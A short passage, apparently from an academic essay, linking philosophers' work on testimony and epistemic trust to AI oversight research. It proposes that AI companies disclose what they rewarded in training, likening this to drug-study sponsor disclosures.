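Oversight researchers have taken up some of the philosophers' questions. Recchia and colleagues want the field to test whether an oversight protocol does better than deferring to the model. Zagzebski and Lange consider the same choice about whether to defer, for human and artificial authorities. Marchal and colleagues start from Hardwig's point that everyone depends on other people's knowledge, and propose that AI systems should earn trust through demonstrated competence, claims others can test, and good intellectual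 conduct.

Goldman's question about interests could also help them. Medical journals ask authors to disclose who paid for a drug study, so that readers can take the sponsor into account. AI companies could similarly publish what they rewarded in training, including how much of the reward depended on users' approval.
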